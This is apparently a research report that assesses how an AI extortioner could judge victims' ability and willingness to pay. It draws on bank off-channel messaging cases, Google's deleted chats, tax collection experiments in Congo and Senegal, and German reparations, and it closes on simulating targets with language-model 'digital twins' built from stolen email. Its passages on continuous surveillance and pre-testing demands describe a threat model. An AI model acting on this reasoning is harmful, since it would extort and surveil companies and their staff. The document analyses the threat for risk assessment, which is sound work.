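In the first large case, the securities arm of the bank JPMorgan Chase agreed in December 2021 to pay $125 million, according to *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the securities regulator. The firm admitted that from at least January 2018 to November 2020 its employees often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and that it preserved none of those messages. The practice was firm-wide and nobody hid it, and managing directors responsible for enforcing the rules also broke them.

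Other firms had done the same. On 27 September 2022 the SEC (2022) announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup. The same day, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2022), which regulates derivatives, ordered 11 institutions to pay over $710 million for related conduct.

One of those orders, the CFTC's *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A.*, describes how one trading desk kept conversations out of the bank's records. The head of the desk routinely told traders, sometimes aloud, to delete messages from their personal phones. In March 2021, when the bank knew the CFTC was investigating some of the desk's trading, he started a group chat on the encrypted app Signal and told a trader to set its messages to disappear after a day. He also asked brokers at two other firms to delete their messages with him.

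In May the CFTC told the bank it wanted to speak to him about such messages. The desk turned off the automatic deletion but sent about 250 more messages on Signal before closing the chat in August. In some, traders discussed particular positions and asked the desk head to approve transactions. Bank of America neither admitted nor denied these findings about the desk, but it admitted the wider practice, including that the vast majority of 30 employees whose phones it examined had broken its rules.

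Most important here, anyone who copied the bank's official archive would have found the trades but not some of the messages in which the desk head approved them. The bank itself could not confirm that it had fully answered the CFTC's earlier subpoenas, because employees had routinely deleted messages that it never had copies of.

The campaign continued for three years. In January 2025 the SEC's *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025) announced its last big round of penalties, including against the investment firms Blackstone and KKR. Choe and Patrone (2026), in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, count about 100 SEC actions and more than $2 billion in fines since December 2021. The CFTC had imposed another $1.124 billion in fines on 22 institutions by 2024.

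Regulators and their critics disagree about why people used private phones. Christy Goldsmith Romero, then a CFTC commissioner, argued in *Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero Regarding Holding Wall Street Accountable* (2022) that tens of thousands of messages were meant to be hidden from regulators and the banks' own compliance staff, and denied that the cases were about people occasionally texting for convenience. Critics whom Choe and Patrone cite reply that the SEC was in effect making firms keep a record of every hallway conversation.

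If people text mainly because it is easy, the missing messages are probably much like the archived ones, and an AI extortioner could guess their general content from those. If people switch to unarchived channels when a subject is delicate, the missing messages are the ones the extortioner would most want, and the archive is a misleading guide to them. The Bank of America desk fits the second explanation, but it is only one desk, and regulators published few of the messages from other firms.

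Banks' official records may also be more complete than most, because banks have to archive what their staff write and pay heavily when they fail to. A port or a utility usually has no comparable duty to capture its managers' texts. Even in finance, the pressure has eased. Nicodemus (2026) reports that in March 2026 SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda said the agency would no longer prioritize cases that concern only off-channel messages. In July, ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the agency's October agenda included a proposal to clarify or remove the phrase that defines which business messages brokers must keep.

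### Google's deleted chats

Google's employees could keep conversations out of the company's records while using its internal chat software. For years, the software deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on, including while Google was defending itself against lawsuits that required it to preserve evidence.

In March 2023 James Donato, the federal judge in Epic Games's lawsuit against Google, found that Google had let hundreds of employees decide for themselves which chats to keep, and had intended to deprive its opponents of the evidence. Some employees had asked colleagues to turn off chat history before discussing sensitive subjects. Donato later told the jury it could assume the lost chats would have hurt Google's case, and in December 2023 the jury found for Epic. By then Google had changed its system to keep the chats of employees involved in litigation.

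Two other federal judges criticized the same practice. In August 2024 Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He declined to punish it for the deletions but wrote that he was taken aback by how far it went to avoid leaving a paper trail. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, ruling on Google's advertising business, wrote that the company's disregard for the rules on preserving evidence might well deserve sanctions.

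Mehta also observed that Google had trained its employees not to create damaging evidence. An outsider who read only the surviving email would therefore see many messages written with a future lawsuit in mind, and might mistake their caution for the company's real view. Google is probably an extreme case, because companies that expect to be sued have the strongest reason to give such training.

### What wider surveillance would catch

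A message on a private phone is still a digital record. The SEC's case against the 16 firms rested partly on messages that the firms collected from a sample of employees' phones. Other people in a conversation may also have copies, since deleting a message from one phone need not remove it from another. The CFTC first learned of Bank of America's WhatsApp use from a third party. An AI that could see into phones as well as company servers would find much of what the banks' archives missed.

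An AI extortioner can read disappearing messages only if it has access before they are deleted. The Bank of America desk's messages vanished after a day from early March until late May 2021. A copy of a trader's phone made during that period would have held at most a day of these messages, while continuous access would have revealed all of them. The same goes for Google's chats, which stayed on the company's servers for 24 hours. Disappearing messages therefore protect much better against someone who copies files once than against someone who keeps access.

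People also switch to more private channels when they think someone is watching. The Bank of America desk went from ordinary text messages to WhatsApp and then to Signal, and in early 2021 its head asked more often for messages to be deleted. He phoned one broker on a Sunday morning to ask him to delete theirs. If the threat of a regulator's subpoena can make people do this, an extortioner who quotes a company's private messages back to it should expect the company to hold its next important conversation in person.

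More speech is now turned into text, so someone reading a company's files can find conversations that once would have left no record. Software can join an online meeting, transcribe it and send a summary to people who weren't there. Otter, which sells such software, reported 25 million users in 2025. Microsoft released Recall that year. Once a user switches it on, it takes frequent screenshots of their computer and makes them searchable. Choe and Patrone write that financial firms also have to consider new records from AI agents' exchanges with customers and from AI-assisted drafting. They report that, according to a senior SEC official, AI-generated records have made firms more confused about what they must keep.

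AI assistants and transcription tools record things that nobody would have written down before. A finance director who asks an AI assistant whether the company's insurance covers a ransom leaves a record of a worry that he might once have raised only by phone. A transcript may include the yard supervisor's remark that the stacks are nearly full, much as the recorded Enron call included the electrician. If such records become routine, an intruder will know much more about a target's capacity than a ransomware gang could have learned from a file server in 2019.

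It is hard to measure how widely companies transcribe their meetings. A count of registered users does not show what share of meetings leaves a transcript, or whether people decide anything in those meetings. Most of the software runs in online meetings, so it would usually miss a talk on the quayside between the port's director and the union's branch secretary. People can also turn a recorder off, and they have most reason to do so when discussing a threat. Lawyers commonly advise clients to keep automatic note-takers out of confidential legal discussions, and a company under extortion is likely to bring in its lawyers on the first day.

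A meeting in person still leaves traces. The participants' calendars may show it, and their phones may show that they were in the same building. If they decide to pay, somebody has to instruct the bank, so an AI with live access could often discover a decision to comply soon after the target made it. A decision to refuse may require no instruction, and a board can discuss the most it would pay without writing it down.

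## Local informants and official records in tax collection in Congo and Senegal

Tax collectors, like extortioners, have to judge who can pay. Some governments have let economists run experiments on how collectors do this, which nobody could do with ransomware gangs. In the Democratic Republic of Congo and Senegal, researchers have compared people who know a place or a trade with people or formulas that work from records.

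The comparison with tax collection is useful for one narrow task, predicting who has money and will hand it over when someone with the power to punish refusal asks for it. It doesn't help with choosing the size of a demand, because the law, not the collector, sets the amount of a tax. Taxation also differs from extortion in that the law treats everyone in the same position alike and exempts some people, and the money is supposed to fund public services. Some people pay tax because they think they should, but nobody pays a blackmailer for that reason. Tax collectors also work in the open and can ask the neighbours.

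Weak states have often left tax collection to local notables, who knew the taxpayers but were hard to supervise. Balán, Bergeron and colleagues (2021), in *Local Elites as State Capacity*, cite an estimate that collecting customs in 17th-century England cost about 20% of the revenue when the state did it and 8% when local elites did it under contract. Their study compared collection by the state and by local elites in a modern city.

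### City chiefs and state agents in Kananga

Kananga, a provincial capital in the Democratic Republic of Congo, has over a million people, and its average household earned $106 a month. In 2018 the provincial government tried to collect a yearly property tax of about $2 on houses built of materials such as mudbrick and about $9 on houses of cement or other durable materials. It had no up-to-date property register, and most of its offices kept paper records. The law provided for fines and court summonses, but officials rarely used them against homeowners.

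The government assigned neighbourhoods to different collectors at random. State agents collected in 110 neighbourhoods. City chiefs, respected long-term residents who settle disputes and organize road repairs, collected in another 111. In 80 more, the local chief briefed state agents before they collected. The tax, the procedures and the collectors' commission, about 30% of the money collected, were the same in all three groups.

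Collectors first went to every house in order, registered it and asked for the tax. They spent the rest of the month revisiting households they chose. Where chiefs collected, 9.5% of owners paid, compared with 6.3% where state agents did, and the chiefs brought in 44% more revenue. Both rates were low, but far above the 0.1% in five neighbourhoods where the government only told owners to pay at the tax ministry.

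The chiefs began collecting from a larger share of households than state agents once collectors could choose which households to revisit. About 42% of households reported a follow-up visit from state agents, and the rate for chiefs was almost the same, so the chiefs did not succeed by working harder. They don't seem to have been more persuasive either. During registration, when collectors could not choose which households to visit, chiefs and state agents collected from similar shares of households, although too few people paid at that stage for this to be strong evidence.

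State agents tended to go back to the better-looking houses. Chiefs were more likely than state agents to skip a good house whose owner was unlikely to pay, and to return to a poor one whose owner probably would. The households chiefs revisited scored higher on an index of less visible traits, such as having ready money, having paid taxes before and thinking well of the government. All of the chiefs' advantage came from houses in the $2 band. Yet among the 228 payers with data on income and ready money, those who paid chiefs had about as much of both as those who paid state agents.

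Knowing whom to revisit was valuable because visits were limited. Suppose a neighbourhood has 120 houses, a collector can revisit 50, and 12 owners would pay if asked again. A collector who picks houses at random will find about five of those owners, while one who knows who they are can reach all 12 in 12 visits. Balán and colleagues accept that state agents could make up much of the difference by revisiting everyone several times, but estimate that after about 20 days in a neighbourhood, the agents' visits cost more than they brought in.

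That limits what the result implies for an AI extortioner, which could message every house in the city for almost nothing. It would need to know whom to approach only if refusals could harm it, for instance because each threat risked exposing it.

### How much a half-day briefing passed on

The government tried both of Hayek's ways of using local knowledge, leaving the decisions to the chiefs in some neighbourhoods and asking them for briefings in 80 others. The briefings matter more here because they test whether someone can write the knowledge down and hand it over.

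After registration, the agents spent half a day with the chief going through the register line by line, with owners' names and photographs of the properties. The chief rated each owner's ability and willingness to pay on a three-point scale. These two measures are close to what this report calls capacity and willingness. The agents wrote down the ratings and then collected the tax without the chief. The neighbourhoods averaged 118 properties, so the chief had perhaps two minutes for each.

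Balán and colleagues compared all three groups of collectors, adjusting for somewhat different working periods. About 5.2% of owners paid when unbriefed state agents collected. Briefing the agents raised the rate by 2.2 percentage points, and having the chief collect raised it by 4.6. With two ratings on a sheet of paper, state agents therefore gained roughly half of the chiefs' advantage. The exact share is uncertain, since the estimate of 2.2 points has a standard error of 0.9, but the remaining difference between chiefs and briefed agents is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

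Among households that agents revisited, the ratings predicted payment. Each extra point for ability was associated with a chance of payment about 8 percentage points higher, and each extra point for willingness with a chance about 6 points higher. Chiefs who did well on a quiz about their residents also seem to have given more useful briefings, though the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers then used the ratings to predict which owners chiefs would have recommended in neighbourhoods where nobody briefed the agents. Those owners were more likely to pay than their neighbours, but the agents were no more likely to visit them.

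The briefings may have fallen short simply because the form didn't ask for everything chiefs could have explained, though some of what chiefs know may also be tacit. Receipts suggest that chiefs collected later in the day, when people may have had more cash, and a three-point scale can't record the time of day. A chief could easily have said "go after the market closes" if asked, so a longer interview might have captured this knowledge. The experiment shows how much one quick form transferred, and a fuller form could transfer more.

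The ratings also depended on chiefs answering honestly. Balán and colleagues checked whether chiefs had used them to settle scores, and found instead that the kinds of owner chiefs rated highly also paid more often where chiefs collected the tax. A chief would have much more reason to lie to an extortioner about his own neighbours.

Chiefs who collected taxes for the government also took bribes. By most of the study's measures they took more than state agents did, by 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points, although one survey question showed no difference. Nearly all the households that admitted to paying a bribe had paid it instead of the tax, and the most common bribe was a third of the lower tax. A collector who knows who can pay is also well placed to make a private deal with them. Martino, who worked for the payers, made a private deal with the extortioner when he sold his clients' limits to BlackCat.

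### Tax audits in Senegal

Senegal's tax authority had more records than the government in Kananga, which had almost none to compare with the chiefs' knowledge. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Senegal's tax inspectors used their own judgement to choose half of the country's annual audits and an algorithm used risk scores to choose the other half. Each firm's score added up warning signs, such as declaring lower sales than its customers' records implied.

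*Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) lists the study's records, which include tax returns, customs data on imports and exports, government payments to firms, and third-party reports of firms' revenue and sales. An extortioner with several stolen databases might cross-check them in much the same way.

The inspectors did better than the algorithm. The algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, and they detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. According to Bachas and colleagues, even a machine-learning algorithm would have detected only moderately more evasion. They think the results fit with the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

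The data were plausibly the main limit in detecting tax evasion, because a firm that evades tax writes its return to look ordinary to the tax authority. If so, a more capable AI with the same records would not do much better. But an extortioner with access to the firm's network might find the real accounts, which the tax authority never saw. The study is therefore better evidence about records that a target prepares for outsiders than about its private files.

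The size of the inspectors' advantage is uncertain because versions of the study give different figures. A 2025 version by Bachas and colleagues, released through the Centre for Economic Policy Research, reports that the algorithm's audits detected 89% less evasion than the inspectors', not 47% less. An earlier abstract by Brockmeyer reports that the two sets of audits detected similar amounts, and that the algorithm's were faster and needed fewer staff. In all versions, inspectors were more likely to carry out the audits they had chosen themselves than those the algorithm had chosen.

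That finding has at least two explanations. Inspectors may have dropped the algorithm's cases because they could tell these would yield nothing. Or they may have put less effort into cases they had not picked, even promising ones. Brockmeyer's abstract reports only that observable differences between the cases do not explain the gap. Under the second explanation, the algorithm's list could have been quite good but produced little because it relied on people who had no stake in it. An AI that chose its demands well but needed a port's staff to carry them out would have a similar weakness.

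### Property values in Dakar

However, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, found that algorithms were clearly better than officials at valuing property in Dakar, Senegal's capital. Sarr also worked on the audit study, so researcher bias is unlikely to explain why the two studies' results differ.

Between 2021 and 2023 the tax administration carried out its first digital property census, covering more than 41,600 properties in the experiment's 94 small areas. In half of the areas, chosen at random, officials valued each property by their own judgement, as they always had. In the rest, an algorithm predicted the value from satellite images and features that officials had noted on their visits. The researchers also tried a simpler formula that used only a property's location and built area. They compared all three methods with the values certified assessors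 had given 2,289 of the properties.

The algorithm's valuations were 45% closer to the assessors' than the officials' were, and the simpler formula's were 56% closer. The algorithm did worse than the formula because it used property features that officials had entered, and some of these were wrong.

Officials undervalued expensive properties most, and Knebelmann and colleagues conclude that they did not know what property was worth. Corruption is an unlikely explanation, because the officials made the same mistake when the researchers showed them photographs of properties and they had nothing to gain. They also valued the same pictured property 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired. These officials were tax staff, so their errors are weak evidence of what a long-standing neighbourhood chief would know.

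Officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties, and they came closer to its accuracy when they had met the owner or when the property was rented. Knebelmann and colleagues recommend that a government that wants to avoid overcharging the poorest owners use officials' judgement for the cheapest fifth of properties and the simple formula for the rest.

The two Senegalese studies disagree partly because the Dakar team could calibrate its algorithms on 4,916 valuations by professional assessors. The audit team had no comparable data on how much tax each firm was evading, so it based its score on international practice about what looks suspicious. An extortioner's position is closer to the audit team's. It may have records of past payments and refusals, but these seldom show the most a target could have paid.

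Property is also unusually easy to assess from outside. An owner can't hide a large building from a satellite, and its price depends heavily on its location. But a property's value is not the same as its owner's ability to pay. State agents in Kananga could judge a house by its walls and roof, and as a result they often visited households that couldn't pay. With a formula like Dakar's, they could have valued each house more accurately, but they still wouldn't have known whether anyone inside had $2 to spare.

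Phone records may come closer to measuring people's ability to pay. Aiken, Blumenstock and co-authors (2022) studied an algorithm that Togo's government used to direct anti-poverty payments, which identified poor people from mobile phone data. Knebelmann and colleagues discuss the study as a related case and describe the process without the algorithm as having performed poorly. If phone data can identify people too poor to get by, they should also help to identify people with money. But a programme that gives money away needs to estimate only people's means, not whether they would rather pay or refuse.

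### Whether the results apply to digitized institutions

To judge what a modern company can afford, an AI would probably need a local informant less than the Kananga study suggests. Balán and colleagues expect the chiefs' advantage to shrink, and eventually disappear, as more of the economy leaves records that a tax ministry can use. Weigel, one of the study's authors, told the American Economic Association that relying on chiefs was "a useful first step" where so little of the economy is formal.

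Much of what the chiefs knew is already in databases elsewhere. Bank records show whether a household has ready money, and tax records show whether it paid last year. An AI that could read both would rely less on a chief, and it could update its information every day.

Evidence from Italy, where records are fuller, supports the same conclusion. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used data on the tax returns and audits of all of Italy's sole proprietors. They estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with an algorithm's choices would raise the evasion detected by as much as 38%. The estimate comes from past audits rather than a trial like Senegal's, and Italian inspectors might also have neglected the cases the algorithm chose. Because the algorithm learned from audits that people had chosen, and would replace only the weakest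 of those choices, the records improved on the inspectors' knowledge without making it unnecessary.

Willingness to pay is harder to infer from a database than ability to pay. In Kananga it depended partly on what people thought of the government, and an AI might infer something similar from a company's email. But a chief who rates a neighbour is predicting the response to a familiar kind of request, and a first ultimatum is unfamiliar.

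The experiments also barely test whether the person asked to pay has the authority to do so. A homeowner in Kananga could pay $2 without approval from a board, insurer or lender, and a firm that owes tax in Senegal is legally required to pay, regardless of how well its directors get along.

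## German reparations, when the creditors could inspect the books

After the First World War, Germany's creditors had troops in the country and a legal right to examine its finances, yet they argued for over a decade about how much it could pay. Enforcing a peace treaty is different from extortion, but to settle on a sum the creditors too had to judge a whole country's capacity, authority and willingness to pay.

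In the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, Germany agreed to give the Allies' Reparation Commission all relevant information and to pass any law needed to carry out the terms, according to John Maynard Keynes's *The economic consequences of the peace*. The German delegates replied that this "annihilated" German democracy. The Commission had an intelligence service, with a bureau in Berlin, that studied German finances, according to the U.S. State Department's *Annex II (1 to 23)*. It also had to hear Germany's evidence about its capacity if Germany asked. The treaty also required the Commission to check that Germans were taxed as heavily as people in the Allied countries. In August 1922, a British member of parliament was still asking what that examination had found (Hansard, 1922).

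### The estimates of 1919

The historian Sally Marks (1978) writes in *The Myths of Reparations* that delegates at the peace conference discussed totals up to 16 times the amount the Allies eventually set. Keynes, who had advised the British delegation and left in protest, arrived at a far lower figure. In *The Capacity of Germany to pay Reparations* (1919), he reasoned that Germany could pay over the long run only in goods, by exporting more than it imported, and he started from its trade statistics.

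Keynes guessed that Germany could improve its trade balance by £100 million a year at pre-war prices. Germany would first have to cover its trade deficit, which had averaged £74 million a year over the five years to 1913, but he assumed that £50 million would be left. He doubled this to £100 million because prices had risen. That could support a debt of about £1.7 billion at 5% interest and 1% repayment a year. He then added gold, ships and other property, and called £2 billion, or 40 billion gold marks, a "safe maximum".

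Subtracting £74 million from £100 million leaves £26 million, not £50 million, and the same method then gives a debt of about £870 million. Subtracting the deficit for 1913 alone, £33 million, gives a debt of more than £2.2 billion. These figures were public, and nobody had tampered with them. The uncertainty came from having to choose which past year resembled Germany's future, and from the initial guess of £100 million.

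Keynes also conceded that Germany might be able to pay substantially more if the Allies spent five or ten years lending to it and building up markets for its goods. Germany's capacity to pay therefore depended partly on what its creditors did.

The treaty left out any such estimate for political reasons. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, had won an election in December 1918 on promises to make Germany pay, and French ministers had raised similar hopes. A sum that experts could defend would have disappointed voters in both countries. The treaty therefore set no total. It required Germany to pay 20 billion gold marks by May 1921 and left the rest to the Commission.

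According to the U.S. State Department's notes on the treaty, Germany made a counter-offer to issue bonds for 20 billion gold marks and accept taxes as heavy as those in any Allied state on the Commission, provided it kept its colonies and merchant fleet, among other conditions. It also wanted German experts to help set the yearly payment, and warned that otherwise somebody would have to collect the direct taxes by force.

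### A bill that was mostly for show

On 27 April 1921 the Commission announced a total of 132 billion gold marks. According to Marks, this was a Belgian compromise between higher French and Italian figures and a lower British one, and the least that public opinion in the continental creditor countries would tolerate.

The London Schedule of Payments, which followed in May, divided the debt into A bonds of 12 billion, B bonds of 38 billion and C bonds of 82 billion. Allied experts knew that Germany could not pay the full 132 billion. According to Marks, the Allies designed the C bonds to mislead their own voters, and the A and B bonds, 50 billion together, reflected what they really thought Germany could pay. She adds that Germany had offered more than this in April. On her account, the published total was more than two and a half times the creditors' own estimate.

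To judge whether Germany could pay 50 billion, the economic historian Albrecht Ritschl compares its debt with that of other governments in *The German Transfer Problem, 1920-1933*. Together with its existing public debt, the A and B bonds left Germany owing 147% of its 1913 national product. In 1920 Britain owed 144% and France 135%. The comparison somewhat understates Germany's burden, because Germany lost a tenth of its territory and population after 1913. It also leaves out that Germany owed most of its debt to foreigners, a difference Ritschl thinks was decisive.

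Ritschl also writes that the Allies considered selling the bonds on international markets but soon gave up the idea, because they expected to find buyers for the A bonds at most. Investors therefore seemed to think Germany would pay about a quarter of what the Allied experts thought it could. The two figures need not conflict, since a bond's price reflects the debtor's willingness to pay as well as its ability.

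### Raising the money and moving it abroad

A German government that wanted to pay had to raise marks at home, through taxes or spending cuts, and then convert them into foreign currency. Economists call the second step the transfer problem. Accominotti, Albers and colleagues (2024) define it as the German government's difficulty in earning enough foreign currency through export surpluses to service its foreign debt.

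Suppose the German government has collected 2 billion marks in taxes and owes the money to France. France can use marks only to buy German goods, so somebody has to exchange them for francs or dollars. If German exporters have earned 2 billion marks more abroad than importers have spent, the foreign currency is available. If they haven't, the government has to borrow abroad, use up its reserves, or keep offering marks for sale until their value falls.

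A country can try to export more by cutting wages and prices, but its export earnings may not rise. If German prices fall by 10% and foreigners buy 20% more, export earnings rise by 8%. If they buy only 5% more, earnings fall by 5.5%. Keynes feared that foreign demand would respond weakly to lower prices and that the necessary wage cuts would be politically impossible.

Foreigners could also refuse German goods. In 1913 more than half of Germany's exports went to countries it later fought in the war. Lloyd George said in 1918 that Germany must pay to the limit of its capacity, but not in a way that would wreck British industries. Marks reports that British leaders later opposed large payments partly because they might increase German exports at the expense of British producers. A British tariff could thus reduce Germany's capacity to pay even if nothing changed in Germany.

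### Default and the Ruhr

Germany paid the first billion gold marks in full in the summer of 1921, while Allied forces held customs posts in the west and an area around Düsseldorf. The Allies then gave up the customs posts. In 1922, when the original schedule called for a little over 3 billion, Germany paid about 435 million in cash, plus some goods. The Allies had agreed to some postponements, but Germany also delivered only about 71% of the coal it owed between January 1920 and January 1922.

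Timber was a clearer test of what Germany could deliver, because the Commission had based the 1922 quotas on Germany's own offer. France had received 29% of its sawn timber quota by the deadlines. A survey of Germany's forests would have shown plenty of timber, but Marks explains that the German government had signed contracts with suppliers at fixed prices in paper marks. When the mark collapsed, nobody could supply timber at those prices, and the government refused to allow negotiations over new ones until late July.

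By late 1922 British and French experts agreed that Germany was deliberately ruining its currency, mainly to escape reparations. Britain nevertheless wanted to suspend payments for four years so that Germany could recover, while France wanted to seize mines, forests or customs posts as security. More information about Germany would hardly have resolved this dispute, since the experts already agreed about what Germany was doing.

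On 11 January 1923, French, Belgian and Italian engineers entered the Ruhr, Germany's main coal district, with French and Belgian troops. The German government called on people there to refuse cooperation, and paid for this resistance by printing money until the mark was worthless. Until the government gave up in September, the occupiers controlled the mines but got little coal or money without the workers' cooperation. Marks puts the occupation's net receipts at nearly 900 million gold marks, most of which came in after the resistance ended. Ritschl calls the proceeds unimpressive and stresses that the occupation was costly for both sides.

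### The Dawes Committee and the Agent General

In January 1924 a committee of experts under the American banker Charles Dawes began to examine German finances. Its leading British member, Josiah Stamp, estimated that taxes at Allied rates would give Germany a surplus of more than 4 billion marks a year for reparations. He thought this was far more than Germany could transfer abroad, so the committee did not insist on those rates.

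Under the Dawes Plan, Germany would pay 1 billion gold marks in the first year, mostly from a foreign loan, and the annual payment would rise to 2.5 billion by the fifth. After that, Germany would pay 2.5 billion a year plus an amount tied to an index of its prosperity. With the index, the creditors didn't have to forecast how rich Germany would become.

The plan also separated Germany's capacity to raise marks from its capacity to convert them into foreign currency. Germany paid marks into an account at its central bank, the Reichsbank, and a committee led by the Agent General for Reparations, an American official in Berlin, decided when it was safe to convert them. If foreign currency ran short, private lenders were repaid first and reparations were delayed.

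Germany then met its obligations almost in full, but in most years it spent much more abroad than it earned there, according to Ritschl's figures. A negative current account in the table means Germany's payments abroad, including reparations, exceeded its foreign earnings.

| Year | Reparations paid (billion reichsmarks) | Current account (billion reichsmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 1.06 | −3.05 |
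| 1926 | 1.19 | −0.04 |
| 1927 | 1.58 | −4.24 |
| 1928 | 1.99 | −3.19 |
| 1929 | 2.34 | −2.47 |
| 1930 | 1.71 | −0.61 |
| 1931 | 0.99 | +1.04 |
| 1932 | 0.16 | +0.26 |

In four of the first five years, Germany's deficit was larger than its entire reparations bill. Foreign loans, mostly American, covered the deficit. A creditor who looked only at the payments would have concluded that Germany could afford them. In 1926, however, Germany came close to paying its way, so the payments were not always beyond what it could earn.

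Ritschl argues that the Dawes Plan gave Germany a reason to borrow. Let *T* be the most foreign currency it could find in a year without harming the mark, *I* the amount due to private lenders and *R* the reparations due. Because private lenders came first, the creditor governments would receive

min(*R*, *T* − *I*).

If *T* is 3 billion and *R* is 2.5 billion, Germany pays reparations in full when it owes private lenders 0.5 billion a year. If it borrows until it owes them 1.5 billion a year, it pays only 1.5 billion in reparations. It hands over 3 billion either way, but in the second case it has had more borrowed money to spend. Lenders were willing to make these loans because they expected to be repaid before the reparations creditors.

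The Agent General's staff could see this happening. Ritschl writes that his annual reports are full of complaints about the unproductive use of foreign loans, which paid for housing, stadiums and underground railways. The Reichsbank tried to limit borrowing by states and cities, but other German authorities undermined the attempt. In 1927 Benjamin Strong, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, predicted that the arrangement would collapse within one or two years and cause the worst depression in history.

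### The Young Plan and the end at Lausanne

A second committee, under the American businessman Owen Young, drew up a new plan in 1929. Germany would pay less than 2.5 billion a year, but for 59 years. The creditors chose that period because they would be repaying their own war debts to the United States for just as long. Only about a third of each payment was unconditional, and Germany could postpone the rest in bad times. Marks says this split hid the gap between what the Allies expected and what Germany thought it could pay.

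The Young Plan also removed most of the protection for private lenders. Because reparations had to be paid first, lenders could count on only *T* − *R*, the amount left over. New lending nearly stopped after a last large loan in 1930. Ritschl therefore dates Germany's debt crisis to 1929, before the Great Depression. Marks puts more weight on the election of September 1930, when Hitler's gains frightened investors into withdrawing their money.

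In June 1931 US President Herbert Hoover proposed suspending payments on all debts between governments for a year. France objected that Germany could at least pay the unconditional part of its reparations. The British Treasury agreed that it could, but argued that only a complete suspension would calm private investors. The creditors excused a payment that they believed Germany could make.

At Lausanne in the summer of 1932, the creditors agreed to accept a final 3 billion gold marks. They never ratified the agreement, and Germany never paid the money. Marks puts total payments since the war at about 20.6 billion gold marks. Nearly 8 billion of that came before May 1921, mostly as credit for state property in lost territories. Ritschl notes that estimates differ widely, with a median of around 30 billion.

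### Could not pay or would not pay

Keynes and his followers argued that the demands exceeded Germany's capacity to pay, and that trying to enforce them would bring hunger and political chaos. Keynes later argued that even a smaller sum might be impossible to transfer.

The French economist Étienne Mantoux replied in 1946 that Nazi Germany had extracted enormous sums from the countries it occupied. He reasoned that if occupied France could pay so much, Germany after 1919 had lacked the will to pay, and the Allies had lacked the determination to make it pay. Ritschl largely agrees, but points out that the Nazis used methods Allied leaders would not have imagined using, and that other historians think the Nazis' exploitation had limited success.

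Marks concludes that Germany could have paid "a good deal more if she had chosen to do so". Her best evidence comes from the German government's archives, which indicate that in 1922 and 1923 its leaders put off reforming taxes and stabilizing the currency in the hope of lower reparations. Stephen Schuker goes further and describes the net result as American reparations to Germany, because American lenders never got much of their money back.

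Ritschl thinks both sides focused too much on Germany's capacity to pay. In his view, payments were limited by how much the creditors could enforce. Sanctions such as the Ruhr occupation hurt the creditors as well as Germany, and the treaty had already taken Germany's overseas assets, so Germany had less to lose by defaulting. This explains why payments rose and fell as the rules changed, which neither a fixed capacity nor a constant refusal to pay explains easily.

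Ritschl also simulated what would have happened if Germany had paid reparations out of export surpluses in the 1920s instead of borrowing. Its slump would have come in the middle of that decade and been milder in the 1930s. On these figures, Germany could have paid, but only by going through a depression early. The simulation uses a simple model of imports and doesn't test whether an elected government would have survived imposing that depression.

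### What better data would have settled

The creditors lacked some facts that fuller records would have supplied. Nobody knew how much wealth Germans had moved abroad. Even in 1931, after years of foreign supervision, a committee of bankers put Germany's short-term foreign debts at 10.3 billion reichsmarks, while the German government claimed 12 billion. Marks notes that the government had a motive to exaggerate. An AI with access to the banks' ledgers could have narrowed such gaps considerably.

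Secret files would also have revealed German intentions. Besides the records on tax reform, Ritschl quotes a foreign ministry memorandum explaining that more foreign borrowing would mean smaller reparations. This is good evidence that private records can expose a target's strategy. That strategy would have surprised the governments concerned less, since British and French experts already suspected Germany of wrecking its own currency. Proof might have mattered more to the British and American public, many of whom believed that Germany couldn't pay.

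The amount Germany could raise in taxes was harder to discover because it changed with the demand. Ritschl writes that a new tax system began to work in 1920, when Germans expected a bill of 20 billion gold marks or slightly more. Revenue rose, and by the summer the central government's budget was nearly balanced. In the autumn, news leaked that the bill would probably be at least 80 billion. Taxpayers held back their returns, officials did little to pursue them, and the government went back to printing money. Critics accused Matthias Erzberger, the minister behind the reform, of colluding with the Allies, and nationalist extremists murdered him in 1921.

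If Ritschl is right, a perfect measurement of Germany's tax revenue in July 1920 would have been badly wrong by December because of the size of the bill. In a simple model of a single demand, asking for more makes refusal more likely but doesn't change the target's capacity. In Ritschl's account, asking for more reduced what the government could collect. He admits that this part of his account is speculative. Other historians blame the inflation on a domestic quarrel over who should bear the taxes, and Marks points to low tax rates and slow collection. But a quarrel over taxes would also have been hard to predict from the government's accounts, and a larger bill would have intensified it.

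Germany did not control other decisions that determined its capacity to pay. For much of the 1920s, politicians and experts hoped that the US Congress would forgive part of what the Allies owed America, which would have let the Allies ask Germany for less. By 1928 it was clear that Congress would not, but nobody could have learned this from files in Berlin in 1924. American trade policy also mattered. In 1933 the new Roosevelt administration accepted that Germany could repay its American lenders only by selling more to the United States than it bought there, and decided it would rather let Germany default.

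## How well language models simulate people and organizations

An AI extortioner might try to find out how its targets would respond to a demand before making it, whereas Germany's creditors could find out only by sending a bill. The AI could use a port's stolen email to simulate the director, the union secretary and the insurer, then present a demand to the simulations and see which ones objected. If the simulations were accurate, the results would be evidence of the real people's authority and willingness to comply.

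Researchers use the term digital twin for a language model that predicts the answers or choices of a particular person or organization from data about them. They have tested twins of thousands of people, but have tested twins of organizations far less often.

### Twins of individual people

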